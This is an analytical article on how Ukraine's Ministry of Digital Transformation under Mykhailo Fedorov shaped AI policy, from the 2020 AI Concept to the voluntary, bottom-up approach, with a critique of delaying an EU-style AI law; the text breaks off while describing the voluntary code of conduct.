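# AI policy at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation under Mykhailo Fedorov

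## The ministry, Fedorov's posts and the 2020 AI Concept

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, known in Ukraine as Mintsyfra, is in charge of online public services, digital skills and civilian policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Mykhailo Fedorov ran it from its creation on 29 August 2019 until 13 January 2026. Under Fedorov, the ministry adopted what it calls a bottom-up approach to AI, in which companies and state bodies start with voluntary tools, such as guidelines and a code of conduct, and a binding law modelled on the European Union's AI Act follows later. The ministry published this sequence in a Roadmap in October 2023 and explained it in a White Paper in June 2024. The government had approved an earlier statement of aims, the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, on 2 December 2020.

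### How the ministry came to lead on AI

The ministry took over from the State Agency on E-governance when Prime Minister Oleksiy Honcharuk formed a new government in August 2019. Fedorov was 28, had advised President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and gave up a newly won seat in parliament to become minister. His main project was the "state in a smartphone", which aimed to put every public service online by 2024. It produced Diia, an app and web portal that gives people digital identity documents and access to public services. The ministry launched Diia on 6 February 2020, and about 23 million Ukrainians were using it by October 2025.

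The ministry's goals for 2024 covered online services, internet coverage, digital skills and the IT sector's share of the economy, with no separate goal for AI. The subject came up in October 2019, when Ukraine joined the AI Recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the Verkhovna Rada Research Service's *Аналітична записка з питань порівняльного законодавства у сфері використання технологій штучного інтелекту*, a briefing on AI law for Ukraine's parliament. The Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, which cover inclusive growth, respect for human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability. The principles are not legally binding, but the government cited them in the 2020 AI Concept.

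The ministry gained an Expert Committee on AI on 21 December 2019, according to the Verkhovna Rada Research Service's companion briefing on public bodies, *Аналітична записка з питань порівняльного законодавства щодо системи і функцій державних органів*. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who headed the committee, wrote in *Ukraine's roadmap to an artificial intelligence future* (2021) that many of the people behind the Concept came from an informal group of industry professionals that had worked together since 2013. The ministry's early advice on AI therefore came largely from people in business, which helps to explain why it later preferred to persuade companies before regulating them.

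Much of the committee's early work concerned universities. In June 2020 the committee and the Ministry of Education and Science presented a plan for business-backed AI laboratories, using a model the Ukrainian Catholic University had already tried. The organisers also promised a standard set of contracts between universities and companies, according to *Лабораторії з досліджень у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a notice from UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian scientific information institute. Committee experts also checked the degree programmes in a ministry catalogue for applicants. To be listed, a bachelor's or two-year master's programme needed at least 40 credits of specialised courses, and a shorter master's needed 30, according to UkrINTEI's *Каталог українських освітніх програм у сфері штучного інтелекту*.

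After the Concept's approval, the philanthropic organisation Luminate agreed to support the ministry and the committee. UkrINTEI's *Підтримка розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту* listed regional AI laboratories and the use of AI in the justice system among their plans. The committee's security and defence working group also drew up recommendations on priorities for military AI, which appeared as the ministry's *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023).

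### What the government approved in 2020

The ministry published a draft of the Concept for public discussion on 21 May 2020. *AI Strategies in Ukraine*, by the law firm CMS, recorded at the time that Ukrainian law did not define AI and that nobody had drafted a regulation. According to CMS, the draft contained general principles on privacy, a plan for an ethics code based on European experience, and a call for special attention to cybersecurity and national defence. A hundred industry experts had discussed the text beforehand, and the ministry hoped that AI would take Ukraine into the world's top ten, according to UkrINTEI's *Обговорення концепції розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* (2020).

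The Cabinet of Ministers approved the Concept on 2 December as order No. 1556-r and told the ministry to write an implementation plan within three months. Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020) noted that the approval was conditional on revision. Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030* quoted Fedorov as saying at the meeting that Ukraine had almost 150 experienced AI suppliers, more than any other country in Eastern Europe, and needed a strategy that both the state and the private sector could understand. An order of this kind instructs ministries but creates no duties for companies.

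The Concept gave Ukraine its first official definition of AI. In the extract given by the Verkhovna Rada Research Service, the definition begins with "an organised set of information technologies". The ministry kept that opening in its 2026 draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, where the definition goes on to cover technologies that perform complex tasks by processing information and that create and use knowledge bases and decision-making models. This describes a whole field, but the EU AI Act attaches its duties to individual systems, so the ministry had to add a second definition to the draft, for an "AI system", that closely follows the EU's.

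The fullest published summary of the Concept, in the economist Androshchuk's *Політика і стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту в країнах світу* (Андрощук, 2023), lists eight fields of state policy.

- education and human capital
- science and innovation
- the economy and business
- cybersecurity
- defence and security
- public administration
- legal regulation
- justice

The tasks ranged from improving access to state data to winning a significant share of the world AI market. One was to bring Ukrainian law on AI into line with international legal acts, a task that led to the later work on the EU AI Act.

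The ministry estimated that all this would need UAH 14.39 million from the state budget over 2021–2023, according to the draft's explanatory note, as cited by Rubryka. Androshchuk put the sum at about $500,000 and compared it with a US investment of $1 billion. The comparison is crude, given the size of the two economies, but $500,000 over three years would hardly have paid for the laboratories, let alone eight fields of policy.

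### What came of it, and who doubted it

The Cabinet approved an action plan for 2021–2024. According to Андрощук, it covered AI degree programmes, measures against AI-enabled cyber threats, agreements with foreign research centres, and AI support for doctors' decisions and telemedicine. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service recorded that the ministry signed a memorandum on military AI with Ukroboronprom, the state arms group, in August 2021. Six months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and Андрощук expected the war to postpone the Concept's 2030 horizon indefinitely.

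It is hard to establish how much of the plan the government carried out. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the *Action Plan for the Implementation of the Concept* (2025) as "initiative complete", but Ukraine's own contact point supplied the entry, and it contains no figures on results. The only specific effect it mentions is AI research to protect the rights of people who have served prison sentences. In the 2026 draft strategy, the Ministry of Digital Transformation credited the Concept with significant progress in digital literacy but called its policy instruments and operational objectives "exhausted". Neither document is detailed enough to check the plan measure by measure.

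Ukraine ranked 57th in the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index for 2020. UkrINTEI's *Концепція розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні* cited this ranking in support of the draft Concept. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service puts Ukraine 60th in 2022. A later draft document from the Ministry of Digital Transformation gives 54th place for 2024 and 41st for 2025, so most of the climb came after the period for which the government had costed the Concept. The ministry's draft also cites a State Statistics Service finding that only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises used any AI capability in 2025. That is a poor result for a Concept whose main purpose was competitiveness, although the war must account for some of it.

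The Concept had drawn doubts from the start. Companies such as Grammarly had grown without significant state support, and many in the industry thought the absence of government had helped. In January 2021, Goncharuk reported "considerable skepticism" when the plans first appeared in late 2020, followed by an encouraging first reaction and little sign of a backlash. This is a participant's view, since Goncharuk led the ministry's own committee, and it was given before there was anything to carry out.

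Androshchuk complained that the state was doing too little. Androshchuk argued that a concept is only a system of opinions, while a strategy commits a government to a course of action, and that Ukraine had approved a concept without any incentives for private developers. If the state could not spend much, it should at least have offered lower taxes and good AI legislation. The ministry partly addressed taxes outside the Concept through Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime for IT firms that had more than 4,100 member companies by April 2026. Ukraine still lacked AI legislation when Androshchuk wrote.

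### The strategy that was never government policy

Some guides to AI policy list a second Ukrainian document from these years, the "National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine 2021–2030", which has a different origin. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, which belongs to the education ministry and the National Academy of Sciences, registered it as a research project in April 2020 under the scientist Anatolii Shevchenko, according to the entry for the institute's *Creation of strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine* (2020). The title page of the resulting document, the institute's *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021), has a line for approval by presidential decree, but the spaces for the decree's date and number are blank.

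In a later version of the institute's draft, the *Strategy of development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine for 2022-2030*, Shevchenko thanked the contributors and invited them to help prepare the final text. In 2023 Androshchuk was still urging the Cabinet to adopt the strategy. The academics also wanted a joint scientific effort to build a "machine of a new generation", which the ministry had never proposed.

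Digital Watch's *National Strategy for the Development of AI in Ukraine for 2021-2030* nevertheless presents the text as a national strategy, without calling it a draft. The mistake is easy to make because Goncharuk called the Concept itself the "National AI Development Strategy". The Ministry of Digital Transformation's explanatory note to a 2026 draft Cabinet order, *Пояснювальна записка до проекту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України*, proposes repealing the Concept and its action plans but mentions no earlier strategy, which suggests that the text was only a draft.

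### Fedorov's wider portfolio

Fedorov held the digital ministry throughout, but his rank and remit in government changed twice.

| Fedorov's post | Dates | AI policy in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Digital Transformation | 29 August 2019 – 20 March 2023 | 2020 Concept; action plan for 2021–2024 |
| Deputy Prime Minister for Innovation, Education, Science and Technology, and Minister of Digital Transformation | 21 March 2023 – 17 July 2025 | Roadmap; White Paper; voluntary code of conduct; WINWIN innovation strategy; wider powers over AI |
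| First Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Digital Transformation | 17 July 2025 – 13 January 2026 | Preparation of an AI strategy to 2030 |

Fedorov took on the innovation portfolio in March 2023, which brought the ministry money and a link to the army. The ministry took over the Ministry of Finance's Ukrainian Startup Fund, which helps young technology firms raise money. In April 2023 the government opened Brave1, a defence technology cluster in which developers turn prototypes into usable weapons. On 31 December 2024 the Cabinet approved WINWIN, an innovation strategy to 2030 that the ministry coordinates. AI is one of WINWIN's 14 priority sectors, and its operational plan provides for an AI centre of excellence and a new government programme on AI.

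Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had been writing AI policy for more than five years before it received formal authority over it. In *Government expands Ministry of Digital powers* (2025), the ministry announced that it would "from now on" be responsible for forming policy on AI, robotics and semiconductors. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation will have more responsibility* connected the change to WINWIN, and NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group that follows the defence sector, pointed to new tasks in supplying the armed forces with robotics and unmanned systems.

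Other bodies kept much of the authority over AI policy. The ministry can draft, but the Cabinet approves strategies, and only parliament can pass laws or ratify treaties. Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 15 May 2025, but the Ministry of Digital Transformation acknowledges that it will take effect for Ukraine only once parliament ratifies it. Other ministries are also responsible for some AI programmes. In April 2024 the Cabinet put the Ministry for Strategic Industries in charge of a state research programme on AI in priority sectors of the economy, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt approves concept of state program on use of AI* (2024). The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), a draft work plan for the coming strategy, assigns its first measure,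 advising businesses on adopting AI, to the economy ministry.

Fedorov moved to the Ministry of Defence on 14 January 2026. Zelenskyy dismissed him on 15 July, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*. RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle* reported that Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko also lost her post in the reshuffle. Unnamed sources told journalists that the cause was a dispute with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities, according to Osmanqizi (2026) in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister*. Eckel, in *'What A Nightmare'*, described a furious public reaction, and protesters in several cities demanded Fedorov's return. In August Fedorov agreed to advise Italy's defence minister while staying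 in Kyiv.

Oleksandr Bornyakov, until then Fedorov's deputy, took charge of the Ministry of Digital Transformation on 14 January 2026, though the ministry's 2026 note on the draft strategy still called him First Deputy Minister. Oksana Ferchuk became minister on 16 July. The voluntary tools date from Fedorov's years, and the task of getting a law passed has gone to successors who were not ministers when the decision was made to put voluntary tools before legislation.

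### The EU AI Act and what candidacy requires

Ukraine intends to follow Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. High-risk systems are safety components in products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, school admissions or credit scoring. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and assess whether the system complies with the rules before it goes on sale. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic material. Most other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no new duties. Developers of general-purpose models follow separate rules overseen by the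 European Commission's AI Office. National market surveillance authorities check the remaining systems and can take dangerous ones off the market.

Becoming an EU candidate in June 2022 did not make any of this Ukrainian law. A candidate has to bring its legislation into line with all EU law by the time it joins, and show that its institutions can enforce it. The European Commission reports on progress every year. Candidate status alone sets no deadline for any single act, so Ukraine has some freedom over when to transpose the AI Act, that is, write its content into national law. On accession the Act would apply directly, as EU regulations do in every member state.

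Enforcing AI rules may prove harder than drafting them, because Ukraine will need authorities with the staff to inspect AI systems. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's 2026 draft strategy lists "limited institutional capacity for supervising AI regulation" among the main threats. Some Ukrainian companies must comply before accession, because the AI Act already covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU.

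## Why the ministry put voluntary tools before a law

When a public debate on AI rules began in Ukraine in 2023, the Ministry of Digital Transformation could write binding rules at once, rely on existing laws, or build a lighter national model like the United Kingdom's or Japan's. It chose a bottom-up approach, with voluntary tools first and a law later. The ministry had good reasons not to attempt a full AI law in wartime, but it had a much weaker answer to who would protect people in the meantime.

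| Option | The ministry's view in 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| Binding rules at once | Ukraine lacks the money and specialists for a regulator, and companies are not ready |
| Existing law only | Courts act too slowly, and the EU expects a dedicated AI law |
| A lighter model, as in the UK or Japan | Both countries have large home markets and no commitment to join the EU |
| Voluntary tools, then an EU-style law | Companies and the state get two to three years to prepare |

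### From the Roadmap to the White Paper

The ministry presented a two-stage plan on 6 October 2023 in the Roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*. In the first stage, lasting two to three years, companies would receive tools to prepare for future rules, the state would study the market and prepare to set up a regulator, and citizens would learn about AI. In the second stage, Ukraine would start to implement the EU AI Act, possibly in steps. Fedorov expected identical legal regimes to make cooperation with European partners easier and attract investment, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*.

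The Roadmap set two conditions for moving to a law. Companies had to have the tools, and existing protections for people's rights had to be no longer sufficient. The ministry did not say who would judge the second condition or how. The White Paper dropped that condition and treats a binding law as necessary for human rights in any case.

In the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, Fedorov wrote that rapid regulation is always risky in a fast-moving field, so the first stage would have "no mandatory requirements or penalties". Companies had a say in the plan from the start. Industry members of the ministry's AI committee helped write the Roadmap, and Ukrainian AI companies attended a strategy session on it, according to the ministry's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023).

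The Ministry of Digital Transformation explained its reasoning in June 2024 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*. The White Paper also describes each tool, explains how a law would follow and invites large AI platforms to cooperate. The Roadmap had listed five goals, including a national brand in AI and a culture of self-regulation. The White Paper lists three equally ranked goals: competitive businesses, human rights and European integration. The ministry concedes that no approach can fully protect both rights and innovation, and gives its own view of where the balance should lie.

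### Who wrote the White Paper and what force it has

The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024) names Hordii Rumiantsev as responsible for drafting it. Two projects of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) supported the work, one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and one on digital transformation. UK Dev, the British government's aid programme, contributed to the second, according to the paper. The paper nonetheless rejects the British model, which suggests that the donors did not dictate its conclusions.

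The White Paper has very little legal weight. The ministry describes it as "analytical material" and says it should not be treated as an analytical document of public policy under the Law on Law-Making Activity. It creates no duties for companies and does not bind the ministry to its own plan. Some guides suggest it has more formal status. AGORA's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as "enacted" on 26 June 2024. Oleh Dubno's slides for lawyers, the Ukrainian Bar Association's *UkrAIne*, call it a public policy document.

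The text is also still a draft. The ministry marked it "version for consultation", asked for comments within three months and promised a final version that the state and business would both accept as a guide for the coming years. It does not appear to have published one. The ministry's *Regulation* page is still based on the June 2024 text, and *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), also relied on it to describe Ukraine's current approach in March 2026. This matters because predictable rules were one of the main benefits the ministry offered companies.

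### Whether Ukraine could have had a law sooner

The ministry argued that no country had long experience of regulating AI. Lawmakers had based e-commerce law on existing trade law, and had adapted data protection law over decades as databases replaced paper files. AI in its present form had no offline predecessor, so they were starting "almost from scratch". The ministry thought Ukraine should learn from other countries' mistakes and avoid being among the first to regulate AI.

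The argument that nobody yet knows which AI rules work overstates how new the problem is. The examples of harm in the ministry's White Paper are automated decisions on hiring, state aid and loans, and countries had laws on all three long before anyone automated them. It is also an odd argument for a ministry that had already decided to copy the EU's law, because the same uncertainty is a reason for caution about the EU's rules.

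Other countries have since passed AI laws. Italy's took effect on 10 October 2025, according to *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту*, a study by the Verkhovna Rada Research Service for Ukraine's parliament. The service's survey of AI legislation abroad, *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчої регламентації використання технологій штучного інтелекту в державах світу* (2026), also covers Vietnam, South Korea, Peru, El Salvador, Japan and some US states. It is too early to know much about the results of these laws, but Ukraine would no longer be among the first countries to pass one.

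Waiting had one benefit, since Ukraine might already have had to start amending its law if it had copied the EU AI Act in 2024. By March 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko could point to uncertainty about the Act because the EU was working on simplifying its rules. Vitek (2025), in *Reviewing Ukraine's Whitepaper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggested that Ukraine might find it easier to align with a more relaxed EU.

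The stronger argument was the cost of a regulator. AI can repeat the same violation many times, so the ministry wanted a regulator that could order a company to stop immediately. It compared this to removing child sexual abuse material from the internet, where waiting for a court decision prolongs the harm to the child. A new authority would need funds, specialists and a separate law on its powers. The British government planned to spend £10 million just on preparing existing regulators for AI, and the ministry believed Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum during the war. Without a regulator, the state could not identify or fine most offenders.

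This is a sound argument against adopting the whole EU AI Act in 2024. But the ministry did not estimate what a Ukrainian regulator would cost or seriously consider dividing the work among existing bodies, as some EU countries have done. According to the Verkhovna Rada Research Service, Lithuania made its communications regulator responsible for market surveillance. A Czech bill would divide supervision among the central bank, the data protection office and the telecommunications office. Using existing agencies in Ukraine would have lowered the cost, though they would still have needed training and staff.

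A few narrow rules would have been even less of a burden. *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (Petriv and Spesyvtseva, 2025) recommends changing the Electoral Code to make campaigns disclose their use of AI or deepfakes. Both writers are lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation. The ministry accepted in the White Paper that sector laws should settle some questions, such as who owns a work made by AI, but proposed no narrow AI rules for the first stage.

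### The EU market and the British and Japanese alternatives

The White Paper cites a study of Ukraine's AI industry to show that EU rules would reach Ukrainian companies anyway. Of the 219 companies surveyed, 125 (57%) had their headquarters abroad and the rest had them in Ukraine. Thirty-four companies, about 15%, built AI products jointly with others or made components for them. The ministry warned that an EU company might avoid a Ukrainian partner that did not comply with the AI Act, because European authorities could penalise the joint product.

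The 57% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may have its headquarters in one country and its customers in another, and "abroad" includes the United States as well as the EU. The ministry did not say how many of the 125 companies were based in the EU or sold there. It wrote that most businesses it consulted understood the case for EU rules and only some were sceptical, but it gave no numbers.

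The ministry also relied on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of international companies to follow EU standards everywhere because maintaining two sets of products and procedures costs more than meeting the stricter standard. This is a good reason to avoid a separate Ukrainian standard, since exporters would have to meet both. But the effect does less to protect people in Ukraine, because it puts no pressure on companies that sell only at home or Ukrainian state bodies that buy AI systems. A national law would make the most difference in these cases.

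The ministry discussed the British and Japanese models in a single paragraph, arguing that both countries could design AI policy around domestic needs because they have large home markets and no commitments to European integration. This is a persuasive argument about what a future law should contain, since a candidate for EU membership would have to replace any home-grown model when it joined. A lighter model also costs money, as the British £10 million shows. Until that law takes effect, though, companies in Ukraine have no AI-specific duties, much like companies in a country with no plans for a law. The main difference is that Ukrainian companies know roughly which rules to expect.

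Ukraine's plan to join the EU explains why the ministry wanted an EU-style law, but not why it wanted to wait. EU officials had told Ukraine in April 2024 not to leave AI unregulated until it joined. Accession was therefore a reason to regulate sooner, while the ministry's argument about money was a reason to wait. The two-stage sequence is a compromise between them.

### Why the ministry left out defence

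Fedorov wrote in the foreword to the White Paper that the defence sector "remains unregulated" and that Ukraine should not limit AI products that help it fight. At the launch of the Roadmap, he had listed some of these uses, including tracking Russian troops and equipment, shooting down missiles and guiding drones to targets.

The ministry argued that restricting military AI on its own would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would adopt no such limits. It also held that only international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, could govern military AI effectively. That would require a new convention or changes to existing ones, and a way to check that states comply.

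The first reason is serious while the war lasts. The second offers little in the near future, because a convention would constrain Russia only if Russia joined it and allowed others to verify its compliance. Humanitarian law already binds Ukrainian forces whether or not they use AI, but it does not provide the oversight the ministry itself considers necessary.

Some of the objections come from researchers at the Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces of Ukraine. In *Addressing the Legal Gaps in AI Regulation for National Security*, Semenenko, Kirsanov and colleagues (2025) call for a specialised law on defence AI with clear definitions, certification and accountability. They write mainly about cybersecurity, not weapons. They surveyed only 30 experts in law, cybersecurity and national security, chosen partly for having published on the subject or helped to draft policy on it, so the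 results are weak evidence of wider military opinion. Their proposal still exposes a gap in the ministry's reasoning, because fear of falling behind Russia is a reason not to ban useful weapons but a poor one for failing to certify software or decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

The EU AI Act also has a military exemption, and Kozhukhar and Petrenko regard the Ukrainian exclusion as consistent with it, but the two have different boundaries. The EU exempts systems according to their purpose, which must be military, defence or national security. Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain that if someone also uses such a system for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, the Act applies and that user must make sure the system complies. The ministry excluded a whole sector and gave no rule for systems that serve both civilian and military ends.

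Such systems are likely to be common in Ukraine, where the same company may sell image recognition to the army and the police. In *On Ensuring Human Rights in the Formation of the Legislative Framework*, the law professor Zaiarnyi (2026) points out that AI is often dual-purpose and opaque, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harm. Petriv and Spesyvtseva want a human to make the final decision when security bodies use AI, for example to check people at the border, and want those bodies to log the system's decisions.

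A law that closely follows the EU text would include the EU's rule on systems with both military and civilian uses. Until then, the boundary between military and civilian systems has little practical effect, because no special AI duties apply to either.

### Who protects people in the meantime

The ministry had some evidence that the public wanted a law. In a survey by the polling company Kantar, cited in the White Paper, 45% of respondents thought Ukraine needed a law on AI, 14% were against and 41% were undecided. Support was higher among people with above-average incomes (53%) and with higher education (51%). The ministry gave no date or sample for this question. Other Kantar surveys in the White Paper were conducted online with 1,000 people aged 18–55 in cities of at least 50,000, so they left out older people and residents of villages and small towns.

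Even with a perfect sample, the survey could show only that more people liked the idea of a law than disliked it. The reported question did not cover the law's timing, cost or content, and many respondents may have had little experience with AI, since only 29.1% said in January 2024 that they used it. The result supports the second stage of the ministry's plan but is not evidence for delaying it.

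Ukrainian lawyers and academics have mostly criticised the lack of a law rather than the two- to three-year schedule. Petriv and Spesyvtseva accept that guidelines are useful, but say the state's main task is to create a regulatory framework, above all on liability for decisions that AI makes or carries out. Zaiarnyi argues that without such a framework Ukraine has no clear way to apply stricter rules to riskier systems, and wants a law and a national AI agency. As evidence of danger, Zaiarnyi reports unjustified disparities in 43% of automated credit decisions. That figure should not carry much weight, because it is not about Ukraine and the source cited is an article by a legal billing company.

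Digital rights groups were also partly involved in the process, which may help explain the mild tone. Tetiana Avdieieva, a senior lawyer at the Digital Security Lab, sits on the ministry's AI committee and co-wrote most of the state's regulatory documents on AI, according to the Center for Civil Liberties' *Tetiana Avdieieva*.

The ministry's main answer is that existing law still applies. Ukrainian data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. Experts from an EU-funded project worked with the ministry and the Ombudsman's office on recommendations for following the law when using AI. The ministry's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* presents these recommendations as a step in carrying out the Roadmap.

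The Verkhovna Rada Research Service regards self-regulation as a useful transitional tool that cannot replace a law, because it does not protect everyone equally or guarantee that anyone answers for violations. Like the ministry, the service favours a gradual approach, but it would reform data protection first, or at least at the same time as introducing an AI law. Ukraine has not fully adopted the standards of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A bill to bring Ukrainian law closer to it, registered in October 2022, has passed only its first reading. The service's studies are not parliament's official position.

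The ministry rejected a law without a regulator because, it argued, a ban and a right to go to court do not work well enough in the digital sphere. Yet people harmed by AI during the first stage have to rely on much the same remedies.

For this period the White Paper also proposed that Ukrainian non-governmental organisations screen complaints about AI and pass serious ones to the platforms for priority treatment. The Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law had agreed in principle to take part. The ministry calculated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations, because they held 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms. But market share cannot establish what share of violations the agreements would cover, because a bank's credit scoring or an employer's screening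 of applicants may involve none of the four companies, and these uses were among those that worried the ministry most.

The final argument for starting with voluntary tools is that an early law would have protected people even less. The ministry expected well-prepared companies to do more for human rights than fines it could not impose. That may be right, but it depends on how many companies use the tools and whether they change their products as a result.

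The period without binding rules was also set to last longer than planned. The first stage was to take at most three years, which would end in October 2026 if counted from the Roadmap. But the government's action plan gave the ministry until the fourth quarter of 2026 to submit a bill to the Cabinet, according to the Verkhovna Rada Research Service. The ministry's working group on AI law has held its first meeting and plans to draft the law during 2026, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Parliament would then have to pass the law, and the ministry has always intended to delay some of the duties further.

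## The voluntary tools and what companies did with them

The ministry meant its voluntary tools to prepare companies for the future law and to give people some protection before parliament passed it. By December 2026 it had published many recommendations, and at least 17 companies had signed a code of conduct. There is much less evidence that companies use the more demanding tools, which involve an outside review of a particular AI product.

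| Tool | State in late 2026 | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | Partly working | Pilot and adaptation planned for 2023–2026; number of assessments unclear |
| Regulatory sandbox | Partly working | Has an organiser; number of AI projects unclear |
| Voluntary labelling | Only announced | Launch unclear |
| Legal advice platform | Only announced | Still a plan in March 2026 |
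| Recommendations | Working | New ones in September and October 2026 |
| Web portal | Partly working | Offers information; full set of tools not ready |
| Voluntary code of conduct | Partly working | 17 signatories; no known public compliance reports |
| Priority complaints to AI platforms | Only announced | Unclear whether any platform agreed |

### Impact assessment and the sandbox

The first tool is an assessment of how an AI product could affect people's rights. The ministry planned to adapt HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for judging effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The White Paper described a set of questions that lead to a rating of low, medium or high impact. Companies could answer them themselves, and state bodies could apply them to their own systems. The ministry thought this would take more work than a data protection assessment, so it promised state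 help.

The timetable on the Ministry of Digital Transformation's AI website has Ukraine joining the HUDERIA pilot in 2023–2024 and adapting the method in 2024–2026. Kozhukhar and Petrenko included the method in their March 2026 overview of first-stage tools, but neither source reports how many assessments have been completed.

A company with a rating such as "medium" would still have to find out which of the EU AI Act's four risk groups its product belongs to.

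The rating helps determine which companies enter the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which they develop or test products against future rules. The ministry expected few places. It planned to favour socially significant products and those with a medium or high impact, and to give small firms and startups some advantage. Experts would then check each product against all the requirements of the coming law, using the EU AI Act as the standard.

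The ministry coordinates the sandbox, an experimental project for AI, blockchain and other new technologies, and the Innovation Development Fund organises it. According to Kozhukhar and Petrenko, the fund advises companies on product safety, legal compliance and intellectual property before they release a product. The ministry scheduled the launch for 2025–2026. It is unclear how many AI projects the fund has admitted. The number matters because the ministry also wanted officials to learn in the sandbox how to inspect AI systems, and a handful of projects would give a future regulator little practice.

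### Labels and legal advice

Under the labelling scheme, a developer would fill in a web form and receive an automatically generated label for its website, with a code that leads to the full disclosure. The ministry compared this to the ingredients list on food. The White Paper lists seven elements:

- training data, including how the developer annotated it
- algorithms, with the main components and their risks
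- decision space, meaning the outputs the system can produce
- privacy measures
- monitoring, meaning how people check automatic results
- interpretation, meaning information that helps to explain a result
- steps to reduce bias

The comparison with food labels is generous, because the developer decides how much to disclose. One company could describe its training data in detail while another wrote a single sentence, and both could display a label. The ministry said a label would not be a certificate or a permit. A careful buyer could still compare two disclosures, or ask why a company had written so little about bias. The ministry planned to use and adapt labelling from 2023 to 2026, but it is unclear whether developers can get a label yet.

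The ministry proposed a legal advice platform for companies without a place in the sandbox. The platform would turn the result of an impact assessment into recommendations, which the company's own lawyers or a law firm working for free would help carry out. In March 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described the platform as a future resource, and the ministry's timetable does not include it.

### Recommendations and the web portal

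The Ministry of Digital Transformation has used recommendations more than any other tool. It issued them first on the media, then on personal data, education and the legal profession. It also wrote a guide for AI developers with the IT Ukraine Association, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM) and others. The guide covers the legal grounds for using personal data, privacy assessments and competition law. It is more practical than a list of principles because it shows good practices beside bad ones.

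On 18 September 2026 the ministry published guidance on using AI for psychological support, with "red lines" in its title. On 22 October it published recommendations for scientists, written with a group of experts. Under these recommendations, researchers may use AI to check spelling, translate their own text or prepare code, but they must disclose its use and may not name it as an author. Reviewers may not hand their assessment of a manuscript to AI. Journals should not reject a paper only because an automatic detector has flagged the text.

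The ministry called these "clear rules", but CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* notes that the ministry's recommendations are non-binding. They could have more effect in science than in most fields, because journals and research institutes can add them to their own policies and reject papers that break them.

It is hard to tell how many people follow the recommendations. CEDEM's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 369 participants in courses on responsible AI use that CEDEM ran with a culture ministry media literacy project. Attendance measures interest, though, and some participants may have changed nothing at work.

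The ministry wanted to put all the tools on one portal, the Responsible AI Centre, where a company could assess a product, get a label, apply to the sandbox and sign the code. The ministry's AI website, partly funded by British aid, explains the bottom-up approach and gives the timetable. The website cannot become the planned portal until the missing tools exist.

### The voluntary code of conduct

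The code of conduct began with a declaration that nine companies signed on 24 September 2024, according to UNN's *9 Ukrainian IT companies sign a declaration*. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, they aimed to finish a code within three months. They met that goal, and 14 companies endorsed the ministry's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use of AI* (2024) on 16 December.

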